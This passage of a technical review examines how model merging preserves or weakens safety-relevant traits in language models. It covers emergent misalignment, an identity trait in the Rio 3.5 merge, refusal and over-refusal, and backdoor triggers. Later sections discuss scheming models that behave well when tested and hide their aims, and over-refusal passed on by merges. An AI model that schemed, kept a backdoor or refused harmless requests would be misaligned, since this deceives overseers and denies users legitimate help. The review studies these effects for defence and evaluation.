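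These tests do not settle whether redundancy is the cause. The same pattern would appear if the narrow behaviour were stronger in the adapters to begin with. As an invented example, suppose an adapter gives bad advice in 88% of answers in its own field (log-odds of +2) and 27% of answers to general questions (log-odds of −1). A merge that lowers both log-odds by 3 would reduce the narrow rate to 27% and the broad rate to 1.8%. It would retain 31% of the narrow behaviour and 7% of the broad one, close to the measured 37% and 10%, despite weakening both by the same amount in log-odds. Zhou and Rodolà argue that the gap reflects how the model encodes the two behaviours. Comparing changes in log-odds instead of percentages would test that claim better.

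The paper's data suggest that a trait's strength affects how much of it survives merging. When merged with the random partner at a mixing weight of α = 0.75, the financial adapter on Qwen kept 87% of its broad misalignment, while the medical adapter on the same base kept 38%. The kind of trait and the merging method were also the same, so a developer could not have predicted either figure from α alone.

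Norm matching also affects the results. When the researchers merged adapters without rescaling the partner, the mathematics adapter produced the same gap at all five weights they tested, but a 10% share of the retrieval adapter removed both behaviours completely. They describe the retrieval adapter as a strongly aligning partner that restores good behaviour throughout the model. Its weight changes may instead have been so much larger than the misaligned adapter's that they dominated the merge even at a 10% share. This explanation is plausible because the same adapter weakened the behaviours gradually after norm matching.

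All of these experiments merged low-rank adapters, which did not change the token embeddings, normalisation layers or output layer. Production merges usually combine every weight, including these. Zhou and Rodolà leave open whether the broad behaviour would also fade first in a full merge.

### Rio 3.5: a full merge outside the laboratory

Rio 3.5 Open is a 397-billion-weight model from IplanRIO, the city of Rio de Janeiro's computing company. A copy of its original description, Manusagents' *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, presents it as post-trained from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and lists no other source. On 14 June 2026, 00INDEX posted a public complaint, *Rio-3.5-Open-397B ≈ 0.6 x Nex-N2_pro + 0.4 x Qwen*, in the code repository of the Shanghai laboratory Nex-AGI, stating that the released weights were a direct blend of Qwen3.5 and Nex-AGI's model, Nex-N2-Pro.

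One part of the evidence was the name the model used for itself. Rio's public service used a system prompt that included "You are Rio". AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) reports that Nex-AGI removed this prompt and asked the model 120 questions about its identity. "Nex" appeared in 95 answers (79.2%), "Nex-AGI" in 88 (73.3%) and "Rio" in none. According to the complaint reproduced in *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026), the model also recited Nex-AGI's backstory word for word.

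A wrong name would be weak evidence of a merge by itself, since it can also come from training answers that another model wrote. Nex-AGI therefore also compared the weights. If Rio is a blend of the two models, then

Rio − Qwen = α (Nex − Qwen)

must hold for every weight matrix, with about the same α each time. The two differences should be collinear, meaning that they point in the same direction and differ only in length.

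| Part of the network | Estimated α | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Expert layers, of which each token uses only a few | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention | about 0.585 | 0.986 |
| Linear-attention projections | about 0.586 | 0.984 |

Separate training is very unlikely to produce such a match. Even the runs that Nikolich and colleagues repeated with a different seed reached a similarity of at most 0.36. A cosine of 0.984 to 0.993 still leaves a remainder 12% to 18% as long as the difference between Rio and Qwen. Rounding may explain this remainder, because large models usually store each weight to only two or three significant digits and the check subtracts nearly equal numbers. A small amount of further training could also explain it, so the figures support a merge more firmly than they support Nex-AGI's further claim that IplanRIO did no training of its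 own.

The developer soon confirmed the merge. The corrected model card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, describes a merge of the two models followed by on-policy distillation from a stronger one. In it, the team says it uploaded the merged weights by mistake instead of the distilled model and promises the correct version. Gonçalves (2026), in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*, reported that IplanRIO gave a similar account to the Brazilian news site TecMundo and said it had chosen merging because it gives good results with little compute. If this account is right, the identity test examined a merge without any later training that could have changed its behaviour, which makes the test more useful here than one of the distilled model would have been.

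Nex-AGI had an interest in the result, because its complaint was about credit and a high count of its own name strengthened its case. AkitaOnRails considers the evidence strong but did not repeat the weight analysis, and tarruda reports the 0.6/0.4 figure as unverified in *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, a compressed version of the model. IplanRIO's admission confirms that a merge took place, but the exact proportions and the 79.2% figure still depend on Nex-AGI's own tests.

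There is also no matching figure for Nex-N2-Pro, but retention is 79% if it names itself in all 120 answers and higher if it does so less often. So if Nex-AGI's count is right, a trait from one source kept at least 79% of its strength at a mixing weight of nearly 0.6. By comparison, broad misalignment kept 10% of its strength on Qwen and 5% on Llama at α = 0.6.

### Why the name survived

The laboratory merges changed the misaligned adapter's direction more than Rio's merge changed that of Nex-N2-Pro. Nex-AGI built its model by post-training Qwen3.5. If it started from the same release that IplanRIO used, the partner's task vector is zero and the merge is simply

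θ₀ + 0.58 τ_Nex,

a shortened version of Nex-AGI's changes with nothing mixed in. In a norm-matched merge at α = 0.6, by contrast, the partner contributes a vector two-thirds as long as the misaligned adapter's share. If the two are unrelated, the combined change has a cosine similarity of only 0.83 with the original adapter, compared with 0.98 or more for Rio. Zhou and Rodolà conclude from their pruning tests that a change of direction destroys these behaviours more readily than the loss of small entries does. They also shrank an adapter without adding a partner and found the same order of fading, but they give no retention figures for that test. How much of the difference between Rio and the laboratory comes from direction is therefore unknown.

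How strongly a trait was trained probably matters too. Developers usually teach a model its name with many direct examples, and a backstory recited word for word suggests that Nex-AGI did so. By contrast, nobody trained the adapters to be broadly misaligned. Under the log-odds model, if Qwen3.5 calls itself Nex in 0.1% of answers (log-odds of −7), a merge at α = 0.58 does so in 79% only if Nex-N2-Pro gets its name right in about 99.9% (log-odds of about +7.4). If Nex-N2-Pro got its name right in 98% of answers (log-odds of +4), the rate after the same merge would be about 35%.

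Zaman and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiments with different numbers of passes through the data, and the results offer direct evidence that longer training leaves more memorised training text in a model. Memorisation can be estimated from their figures by taking a model's perplexity on text from one branch's training set as a percentage of its perplexity on new text. Lower percentages mean stronger memorisation.

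| Passes through the data | Branch alone | Average of three branches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 69% |
| 10 | 14% | 50% |
| 15 | 6% | 37% |
| 20 | 3% | 29% |

When one branch was trained for 20 passes over its news text, the merged model remembered that text better than the branch itself had after 5 passes. All the branches had equal weight in the merge, so the extra training accounts for the difference. Memorised news and a name are different traits, but both come from repeated exposure to particular text.

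The other model in a merge can also weaken a trait. Qwen3.5 presumably gives its own name when a user asks, which competes with "Nex". But if Qwen3.5 was also Nex-AGI's starting point, Nex-AGI's training had already overcome this preference, and the merge added no new training against "Nex". The retrieval adapter, by contrast, may have added changes that favoured good answers. Over-refusal or flattery should likewise be more likely to survive a merge with a branch that was never trained on the relevant prompts than a merge with one whose training corrected the habit.

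Part of the difference may come from the tests. The first few words of an answer determine which name the model gives, and the rest tends to agree with them. A harmful answer to a general question usually takes several harmful choices in a row, so the rate of harmful answers should fall faster, as in the earlier example of two successive choices. The models also differed in size, with 8 and 14 billion weights in the laboratory and 397 billion in Rio.

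Both of Rio's source models are public, so a laboratory with enough computing power could test which of these explanations is more likely. It could merge the two models at several values of α and count how often each merge calls itself Nex, then repeat the test by merging Nex-AGI's model with an unrelated one whose weight changes are equally large. If the name still survived, strength of training would be the more likely explanation, whereas if it disappeared, the more likely explanation would be that Rio's merge had no competing weight changes.

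## Refusal and harm recognition after merging

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but merging handles the weight changes behind refusal like any others. A merge can weaken refusal, or preserve it while the model loses its finer judgement of how harmful a request is. It can also pass on side effects of safety training, such as refusing harmless requests.

### One poorly aligned model

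In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) merged models with expertise in particular fields and found that popular merging methods passed on a poorly aligned model's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. They measured safety by using Llama Guard, a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe, to classify the merged models' answers to fixed prompts.

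In the log-odds model, one bad branch can weaken refusal even when most branches are sound. Suppose three branches refuse 95% of harmful requests (log-odds of +3) and a fourth refuses 1.8% (−4). Merging all four with equal weights gives log-odds of +1.25, or a refusal rate of 78%. The merged model answers 22% of harmful requests, compared with 5% for each of the three sound branches.

Hammoud and colleagues proposed a remedy in which they generate synthetic examples of safe behaviour and of each field's tasks, then tune the merge on both. This made safety one of the skills the search selects for, and the resulting models did well on both expertise and safety. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer has to repeat this optimisation for every merge.

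### Adding a skill to a model that already refuses

Ma and colleagues merged two kinds of donor model into instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One kind was trained on mathematics, and the other was a public "uncensored" model whose makers had removed its refusals. They used four merging rules and five mixing weights, which produced 120 merged models. They gave each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models both labeled it harmful.

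Before merging, Qwen answered 20% of the requests harmfully, Llama 17% and Mistral 48%. Adding the mathematics donor did not raise the rate on Qwen or Llama at any mixing weight. The rate fell to as little as 9% on Qwen and 7% on Llama, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of this apparent improvement to how copyright requests were scored. On Mistral, whose refusal was already weak before merging, both donors raised the rate to between 51% and 65%, even though the mathematics donor was harmless.

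The uncensored donor raised the rate to 61% on Qwen and 54% on Llama at the highest mixing weight. At α = 0.6, where α is the donor's share, task arithmetic produced rates of 46% on Qwen and 31% on Llama. The merges therefore retained roughly 64% and 37% of the donor's effect, far more than the share of emergent misalignment that remained at the same mixing weight. As in Rio's merge, no second task vector interfered with the donor's changes.

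The choice of merging rule made little difference. Results from the four rules were within 3.5 percentage points of each other, probably because TIES has no conflicting signs to resolve when there is only one task vector.

The researchers also looked for a warning sign in the weights. They compared Qwen with a version edited to remove the internal direction that produces refusal, and used the difference to define a "safety subspace". About 99% of the uncensored donor's weight change, measured by squared length, was in this subspace, compared with 0.1% of the mathematics donor's. But the uncensored donor was made with the same editing recipe, so its high overlap was partly a result of how the subspace was defined. Another donor, which had learned not to refuse through fine-tuning and preference training, had an overlap of 0.1%, yet merging it at α = 0.6 raised Qwen's rate of harmful answers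 from 20% to 47%. A small overlap with known safety directions is therefore weak evidence that merging a donor will leave refusal intact.

These rates are for plain requests, on which merges based on Qwen and Llama looked about equally safe. The Qwen merges were much easier to break with deliberate attacks, but much of that weakness was already in Qwen before the merge.

### Refusing and grading harm

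A merge can also combine two kinds of safety training. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two branches from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. The grading branch learned to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale from about 9,000 CARES examples. The refusal branch learned to refuse harmful requests disguised to get past safety training from about 262,000 WildJailbreak examples. Training updated all the weights in both branches and used the same settings for each.

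The researchers merged the branches at α = 0.5 under four rules. The last column, calculated from the published rates of compliance, shows over-refusal.

| Model | Harm grades correct | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 7.1% |
| Grading branch | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Refusal branch | 0.8% | 88.0% | 26.2% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 19.0% |
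| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 19.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 25.7% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 27.1% |

Every merge kept at least 92% of the refusal branch's refusals but no more than 17% of the grading branch's accuracy. Over-refusal, an unintended effect of the refusal training, also survived. Only one branch had it, but the linear merge kept 73% of it and the two TIES variants kept nearly all of it. A developer who tested only adversarial prompts would judge all four merges successful and miss both the over-refusal and the loss of grading accuracy.

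The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so the branches did not change the weights in opposite directions overall. But the refusal branch changed each layer four to five times as much. Its task vector had a length of 0.84 to 1.41 per layer, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the grading branch. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this difference in size caused the collapse.

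The argument fits TIES well, because trimming and sign election both favour large changes. Where the branches changed a weight in opposite directions, TIES chose the refusal branch's direction 73.5% of the time. This may also be why TIES preserved refusal here even though it preserved emergent misalignment poorly in Zhou and Rodolà's norm-matched merges.

The task vectors' sizes less obviously explain the linear merge's result, because that method halves both vectors whatever their lengths. SLERP gives no separate evidence, because the merging software switches to a linear average when the models' weights are this similar. A large refusal vector could still disrupt the internal values that grading depends on, or half of the grading vector might be too little to produce correct grades even without the refusal vector. Testing the starting model with only half of the grading vector added would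 separate these explanations.

### What changed when the branches had equal amounts of data

To reduce the difference in size, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal branch on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges.

| Model | Harm grades correct | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal branch, 9,000 examples | 0.4% | 77.0% | 30.9% |
| Linear merge | 10.5% | 58.8% | 18.1% |
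| SLERP merge | 10.5% | 58.8% | 18.1% |
| TIES merge | 0.4% | 69.2% | 20.9% |
| DARE with TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Grading became slightly worse under linear merging and stayed near zero under TIES, although it should have recovered if size were the whole explanation. Only DARE with TIES improved it, but that merge refused 29.2% of the time, against 28.7% for the starting model, so it had lost nearly all the effect of the refusal training. Another random draw might give a different result.

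The researchers interpret the run as causal evidence for the size explanation, but note that the retrained branch was also weaker at refusing. They report that the share of weights changed by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%, which shows that large changes became rare but doesn't give the new length of the task vector. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) provides a basis for a rough estimate. It reports that when two specialists were trained for different lengths of time, a measure of the disagreement between their task vectors grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. If length grows in the same way, 29 times as much data makes a task vector about 5.4 times as long, close to the observed difference. The matched branches' task vectors would then have been about equally long, yet the linear merge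 still kept 76% of the refusals and only 14% of the grading accuracy.

Choudhary and colleagues leave to future work a more direct test, which is to rescale the original task vectors to equal length before merging. Lee and colleagues routinely rescale task vectors this way, but they study skills rather than safety. When they rescaled and merged a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist based on Qwen2.5-7B by task arithmetic, the merged model solved 22.0% of school mathematics problems, although the specialists had solved 84.4% and 81.8%. Equal lengths therefore don't guarantee that a behaviour survives, even when both specialists have it. Across 22 merges, the amount of sign conflict also failed to identify which ones collapsed, and the collapsed merges tended to have less of it than the others.

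### Lost judgement or missing labels

The starting model got 0.3% of the harm grades right. Guessing among four grades would give about 25%, so it must have rarely produced a valid grade. Fine-tuning taught the grading branch an answer format as well as a way of judging prompts, and the accuracy score depends on both.

The linear merge's 12.7% accuracy is also below chance. The merged model could reach this score by grading one prompt in six as accurately as the grading branch does and refusing or answering the rest, or by grading about half of the prompts at random. The published accuracy fits either case, so it shows that the model no longer reports harm grades reliably, but not that it can no longer recognise harm.

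*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* makes this distinction plausible by identifying one internal direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction can make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing its judgement of harm. *HARC* (2026) builds on this separation with a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions. A merge could therefore strengthen refusal and leave the judgement of harm intact but unused. One could test this by comparing the probabilities that a merged model gives to the four grades, excluding every other reply.

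Choudhary and colleagues looked for the damage in the attention heads instead. They tested the model's 104 heads by replacing each one's output with an average value, and searched for the smallest set of heads that kept performance within 3% of the original. The grading branch needed 76 heads and the refusal branch needed 63, with 46 in common. The table shows how many of the heads needed by only one branch were still needed after each merge.

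| Merge | Grading heads, of 30 | Refusal heads, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 13 | 14 |
| SLERP | 20 | 12 |
| TIES | 13 | 13 |
| DARE with TIES | 18 | 5 |

The linear and SLERP merges had almost the same weights and scores, yet the analysis found 13 surviving grading heads in one and 20 in the other. Differences of this size can evidently come from the search itself, which the researchers acknowledge finds one workable set of heads among several. The linear and TIES results are therefore weak evidence that merging selectively destroys grading heads, although they seem to show it. The number of surviving heads also does not predict behaviour, since DARE with TIES kept the fewest refusal heads and refused most often. A firmer finding is that every merge kept about half or more of the heads that grading needed but still did not grade well. The failure must lie partly in what those heads compute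 or in how later layers use their output.

### Moving an assistant back towards its base model

Some developers merge an instruction-tuned model with its base model to undo side effects of post-training. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) used this method to reduce overconfidence. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the probability a model gives its answers and how often those answers are right. In Gemma-3-12B, post-training had raised this error from 0.02 to 0.53 on a difficult knowledge test. When the two models were merged in equal parts, the error fell to 0.27, and the merged model answered more questions correctly than either original.

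The base model has had no safety training, so merging it with the instruction-tuned model weakens refusal along with overconfidence. Hu and colleagues therefore ran two safety tests at nine mixing weights. ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups, some of them hateful. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. In the table, α is the instruction-tuned model's share of the merge, and each percentage is how much of the change from post-training remained in the merged Gemma model.

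| α | Overconfidence | Instruction following | ToxiGen safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 98% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 62% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 49% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 28% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 3% | 0% |

Overconfidence, the unintended trait, faded almost in proportion to α, the base model's share of the merge. The ToxiGen score fell much faster. A 10% share for the base model lowered it from 86.4 to 58.2 but barely changed instruction following. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same merge lowered the score from 82.8 to 58.1.

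Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of toxic generation, but in their experiments it may have measured how well models recognize toxic text. *Eureka* (2024), an evaluation of large models, distinguishes between asking a model to label ToxiGen's statements and asking it to continue them. Hu and colleagues ran their tests with the LM Evaluation Harness, a standard testing program whose ToxiGen task is described as classifying text as hateful or not. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also used ToxiGen as a multiple-choice test and scored it by accuracy.

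The scores suggest that the merged models may have stopped distinguishing hateful statements from harmless ones in their answers, much as the Gemma merges in Choudhary and colleagues' study stopped grading harm. Gemma's base model and its first three merges all scored exactly 43.2%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Models that gave every statement the same label would all get this score if 43.2% of the statements had that label. Always choosing the other label would score 56.8%, close to the Qwen merges' 57.8% to 59.3%.

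Gemma's score hardly changed between α = 0.8 and α = 0.9 (58.1 and 58.2), then rose by 28 points at α = 1. This jump calls for caution because it could come from a real threshold or from a difference in how the researchers prompted the merged models and the released assistants. Tests between α = 0.9 and α = 1 with identical prompts would show which it was.

### Does the public base model set a safety floor?

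Hu and colleagues argue that merging a base model with its instruction-tuned version creates no new risk when the base model is already public. They reason that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model, which they call the "safety floor".

The paper's results do not quite support this. All nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen. On WMDP, where a higher score means more hazardous knowledge, 15 of the 18 merges scored above both source models. The increases were small, at most 2.6 points over the base model, and some may be noise. But they match the paper's main finding that merged models often answer more questions correctly than either source, and nothing in the method would prevent that gain from extending to questions about dangerous subjects.

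A model's danger depends on a combination of traits. A base model may have hazardous knowledge and no tendency to refuse, but it follows instructions poorly. Gemma's base model scored 19% on the instruction-following test, and the merge at α = 0.9 scored 76%. If that merge has also lost much of its refusal training, it could be more useful to someone planning harm than either the base model, which would be harder to direct, or the assistant, which would refuse. Neither safety test measured whether the merged models would comply with harmful requests, so the size of this effect is unknown.

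The argument is stronger for determined attackers. They can already fine-tune a public base model to follow instructions or download an uncensored assistant like the one in Ma and colleagues' experiments, so a careless merge adds little to what they can do. The argument doesn't cover people who use a product built on the merged model and expect the original assistant's safeguards. It also doesn't apply to a closed model whose base was never released, because attackers don't already have that base to fine-tune.

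### What helps a safety behaviour survive

The best-supported factor in helping a behaviour survive merging is that the other models already have it. Refusal survived merging with a mathematics model in Qwen and Llama, which both refused reliably beforehand. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, the starting model also had some refusal behaviour, refusing 28.7% of adversarial prompts, but it got almost no harm grades right.

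The log-odds model roughly estimates how much this head start mattered. Averaging the log-odds of the refusal and grading branches predicts that the linear merge would refuse 20% of adversarial prompts. If the grading branch's tendency to reply with a grade disappears when halved, the starting model is the better comparison. Averaging its log-odds with the refusal branch's predicts 63%, and the same calculation for the branch trained on less data predicts 54%. The measured rates were 81% and 59% respectively, so the starting model's own refusals account for much of the result, though not all of it in the first case.

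A developer can also deliberately add the missing behaviour. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues interpolated between the weight changes from specialist training and those from safety training. This made the specialist models safer while keeping them useful.

The size of a weight change matters most under merging rules such as TIES, which select changes by size. Size is a poor guide to whether a safety behaviour should be kept, since a branch's task vector can be long simply because it had more training examples. When the larger update also makes the model refuse harmless requests, these rules favour that side effect too.

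Emergent misalignment faded before the narrow bad advice did, even though it applied to many kinds of request, so that kind of breadth did not protect it. Coarse behaviours, however, do seem to survive merging better than finely graded ones. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of an answer and on roughly one internal direction, so a partial push along that direction can be enough to start a refusal. To grade harm correctly, a model must use the right format and choose the right one of four levels, and a merged model that fails at either step gets no credit.

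## Behaviours that appear only under a trigger

A conditional disposition affects a model's behaviour only when a particular cue, or trigger, is present. *Have You Merged My Model?* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a harmless example, a version of Llama 2 Chat watermarked to answer normally when its weights were rounded to 8-bit integers but to reply that the user had activated a watermark when it ran at full precision. The message appeared in 98% of tests at full precision and in none at 8 bits, so a developer who tested only the 8-bit version would have missed the watermark.

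Ordinary tests miss triggered behaviour because their prompts rarely contain the trigger. Even if one prompt in 10,000 includes it, the average score changes by at most 0.01 percentage points. A developer who merges a branch with a hidden trigger therefore can't tell from benchmark scores whether the merge removed the behaviour.

### Backdoors and scheming

A backdoor is a conditional behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model, usually through training examples that pair a trigger with a chosen response. A scheming model pursues hidden aims while appearing to share its developer's. It might behave well whenever it expects to be tested, and act on its own aims when it sees a good opportunity.

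In both cases, good behaviour on ordinary prompts is weak evidence about what the model will do under other conditions. Merging can change both, because both depend on the weights. Backdoors are much easier to study, because the experimenter knows the trigger and can measure the response before and after a merge.

A backdoor can be little more than a memorised link between a fixed pattern and a fixed response. A scheming model would have to judge its situation and choose actions that fit its aim, so neither the cue nor the response would be fixed, and the developer might know neither. Scheming would also need general abilities such as planning and noticing oversight. All the branches probably have these abilities, so a merge should preserve them even if it weakens the hidden aim. The merge could also weaken the model's concealment before its aim, making it easier to catch, but backdoor experiments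 can't show which would weaken first.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a single branch, but scheming would probably arise as a side effect of training that other branches may also have had.

### Merging as a defence

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed merging models to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger or having the training data. They fine-tuned copies of BERT on four tasks: judging movie reviews, detecting offensive tweets, sorting news by topic, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. For each task they trained one clean model and five models with different backdoors, each with triggers in 20% of its training examples. They then merged models by taking equal averages of their weights.

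The table shows how often triggered movie reviews received the attacker's label, "negative".

| Trigger | Backdoored model | Merged with one clean model | Five backdoored models merged | All six merged | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
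| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words linked to the label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The last column matters because even a clean model mislabels some of these texts. Merging all six models brought every trigger close to the clean model's rate. On the other tasks, the average success rate fell from 96.8% to 50.5% for tweets (42.4% for clean models), from 91.0% to 2.8% for news (2.1%) and from 98.9% to 26.5% for question pairs (15.4%). Average accuracy on normal text changed by at most one percentage point on any task.

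Merging five backdoored models weakened every trigger more than merging one backdoored model with a clean one. Each backdoored model had a mixing weight of 0.2 in the five-model merge but 0.5 in the merge with a clean model, so this comparison doesn't show that backdoored partners are better.

*Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer comparison, with two RoBERTa models in each merge. On movie reviews, the rare-word trigger succeeded 39.3% of the time after a merge with a clean model, and between 56.3% and 74.0% of the time after a merge with a model that had a different backdoor. One possible reason is that all the backdoors led to the same label, so a backdoored partner counteracted the trigger less than a clean one did. The pattern was less regular on two other datasets.

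Arora and colleagues also tested language models that generate text. One, from a backdoor-detection competition, produced a harmful target string in 98.5% of triggered answers. Merging it equally with a clean model cut that rate to 2.0%. A long string is easy to disrupt because it depends on many successive choices. The backdoored model also did worse on four ordinary benchmarks, and the merged model kept between 34% and 53% of that damage, a much larger share than it kept of the triggered behaviour.

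### When the trigger still works

A simple model shows why the number and type of partners matter. For a triggered text, let P be the margin by which the backdoored branch scores the attacker's label above the correct one. Let Q be the margin by which each partner prefers the correct label. If the merge averages the scores, it gives the attacker's label when

αP > (1 − α)Q.

In an equal merge of n models, one of them backdoored, this condition becomes P > (n − 1)Q. If P is 2.5 times Q, the trigger works fully in merges of two or three models and fails in merges of four or more. The formula does not include how often users type the trigger, so a trigger's rarity does not affect whether the conditional behaviour survives the merge.

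In experiments, merging can sharply change how often a trigger works. When Li and colleagues merged three models with different backdoors, the rare-word trigger succeeded only 5.9% to 10.8% of the time, far less often than when they merged two. Cong and colleagues gave Llama 2 Chat a fingerprint, a secret prompt with a fixed reply that proves ownership, and merged it with a mathematics model by linear averaging. None of the eight test prompts produced the reply when the fingerprinted model's weight (α) was 0.3, six did at 0.5, and all eight did at 0.6. Eight prompts are too few to locate the threshold precisely.

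Under TIES, all eight worked at α = 0.3 and above. TIES can keep a change at full size when only one branch has it, which may explain the difference. The full-precision watermark was much more fragile under linear averaging. It never appeared at α = 0.6 or below, and reached 43.5% only at 0.8. Both experiments used the same base model and merge partner, so how a conditional behaviour is built into the weights can matter as much as the mixing weight.

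Training a backdoored model for longer can make its trigger work more often after merging. When Arora and colleagues merged a backdoored model trained for nine passes through its data with a clean one trained for three, the trigger still worked 67.3% of the time, the highest rate among the combinations of training lengths they tried.

How well a backdoor survives merging depends partly on the partner model's training. The researchers merged the movie-review model that had the rare-word backdoor with clean models trained on other collections of reviews. The trigger still worked 99.5% of the time after an equal merge with an IMDb model, and 78.0% with an Amazon model. Merging the backdoored model with IMDb, Amazon and Yelp models together reduced the success rate to 13.1%. Merging with a clean model therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor, even if the clean model was trained for nearly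 the same task.

Merging a backdoored model with models trained for other tasks may do little to weaken the backdoor. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged two backdoored image classifiers with four clean ones, each trained for a different task. Even with the merging method that they describe as state of the art, the triggers worked more than 70% of the time on the two backdoored models' tasks. The triggers also became more effective on a task whose specialist model was clean. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew neither the other models nor the merging method. Merging specialist models is closer to this case than to one in which every other model has learned the correct answer to the triggered text.

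Behaviours designed to survive merging can do so. *MergePrint* (2024) and *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) show this for ownership marks, and studies cited by Zhu, Hu and colleagues in *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) show it for backdoors.

### Conflicting information

In *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a second model on about a tenth of the clean data and merged it with the backdoored model. They also added outside information to the prompt to challenge the backdoored answer. In a Llama model that sorted texts by emotion, one backdoor's success rate fell from 99.7% to 8.4% with merging alone, to 84.9% with the added information alone and to 8.0% with both. Accuracy on normal texts fell from 93.3% to 91.9%.

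A further experiment had the opposite result. The researchers merged a model fine-tuned on clean examples with one fine-tuned on backdoored examples. Both models used the same emotion dataset, and what the researchers call "different tasks" were the normal and triggered responses. The table compares this merge with a successful use of the defence on the same dataset.

| Merge | Trigger success | Accuracy on normal texts |
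|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model and a model trained on a little clean data | 8% | 92% |
| Model trained on clean data and a model trained on backdoored data | 83% | 92% |

A developer who looked only at normal accuracy could not tell these two merges apart.

Chen and colleagues explain that merged models usually inherit what each source model was trained to do. In the successful defence, the backdoored model had learned normal and triggered responses together. In the second merge, one model had learned only the triggered responses, which may have given it a larger margin P.

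That model may not have needed the trigger. In a related test, a model trained only on backdoored examples got every normal text wrong, presumably because it always gave the attacker's answer. If the model in the second merge did the same, then one source model always showed the behaviour, the other almost never did, and the behaviour came to depend on the trigger only after the researchers merged them.

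### Chance, ancestry and scheming

If one branch becomes a schemer by chance, for example because of its random seed, averaging it with branches that did not should weaken the disposition, because the others lack the hidden aim and push towards the intended behaviour. Averaging offers no such protection if the branches' common starting point already schemed, because the merged model contains all of that starting point. The disposition then disappears only if the branches' later training counteracts it. A training signal common to all branches could also make each of them scheme after they separate.

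The backdoor experiments partly support the first half of this argument. Triggers present in only one branch usually became much weaker after merging, especially when several partners had learned the correct response. But some survived almost intact in an equal-weight merge with one clean partner, and others survived merges with specialists for different tasks. A scheming branch that behaves especially well on inputs that look like tests might also get a large mixing weight.

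The best direct evidence for the second half comes from Zaman and colleagues' text classifiers, whose planted shortcuts were in effect backdoors. Averaging the models removed the shortcuts that only one model had learned but kept the one they shared.

Li and colleagues tested an intermediate case by merging four models, two with one backdoor and two with another. The triggers worked as often as they did when only one model from each pair was merged. This would be expected if a backdoor's total weight in the merge determines how often its trigger works. However, the figures match to the decimal in all three combinations, so each pair may have been two copies of the same model. They did not test merging models that all had the same trigger and response.

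Common ancestry also matters only if the disposition survives the branches' separate training, as backdoors can. Arora and colleagues tested a backdoor placed in BERT's pretrained weights and found that it remained after fine-tuning on clean movie reviews. Merging neutralised it, but the other models did not share the altered weights, so the backdoor was in only one branch. If all the models had started from the altered weights, the merge would have had no clean ancestor to draw on. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which backdoors in language models persisted through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

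A common training signal is a less certain route than common ancestry, because it could give different branches different hidden aims. In a roughly parallel test, Li and colleagues merged two models that had learned opposite responses to the same trigger. In the merged model, the trigger turned 78.0% of positive reviews negative but only 2.4% of negative reviews positive, so one response largely prevailed instead of the two cancelling out. Conflicting hidden aims might behave similarly, but the test used fixed labels, which are a poor substitute for an aim that guides many different actions.

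The common-origin case may be more likely in production, because branches usually share their pretraining and often a reward model, and because repeated merging can spread a disposition from one branch to others.

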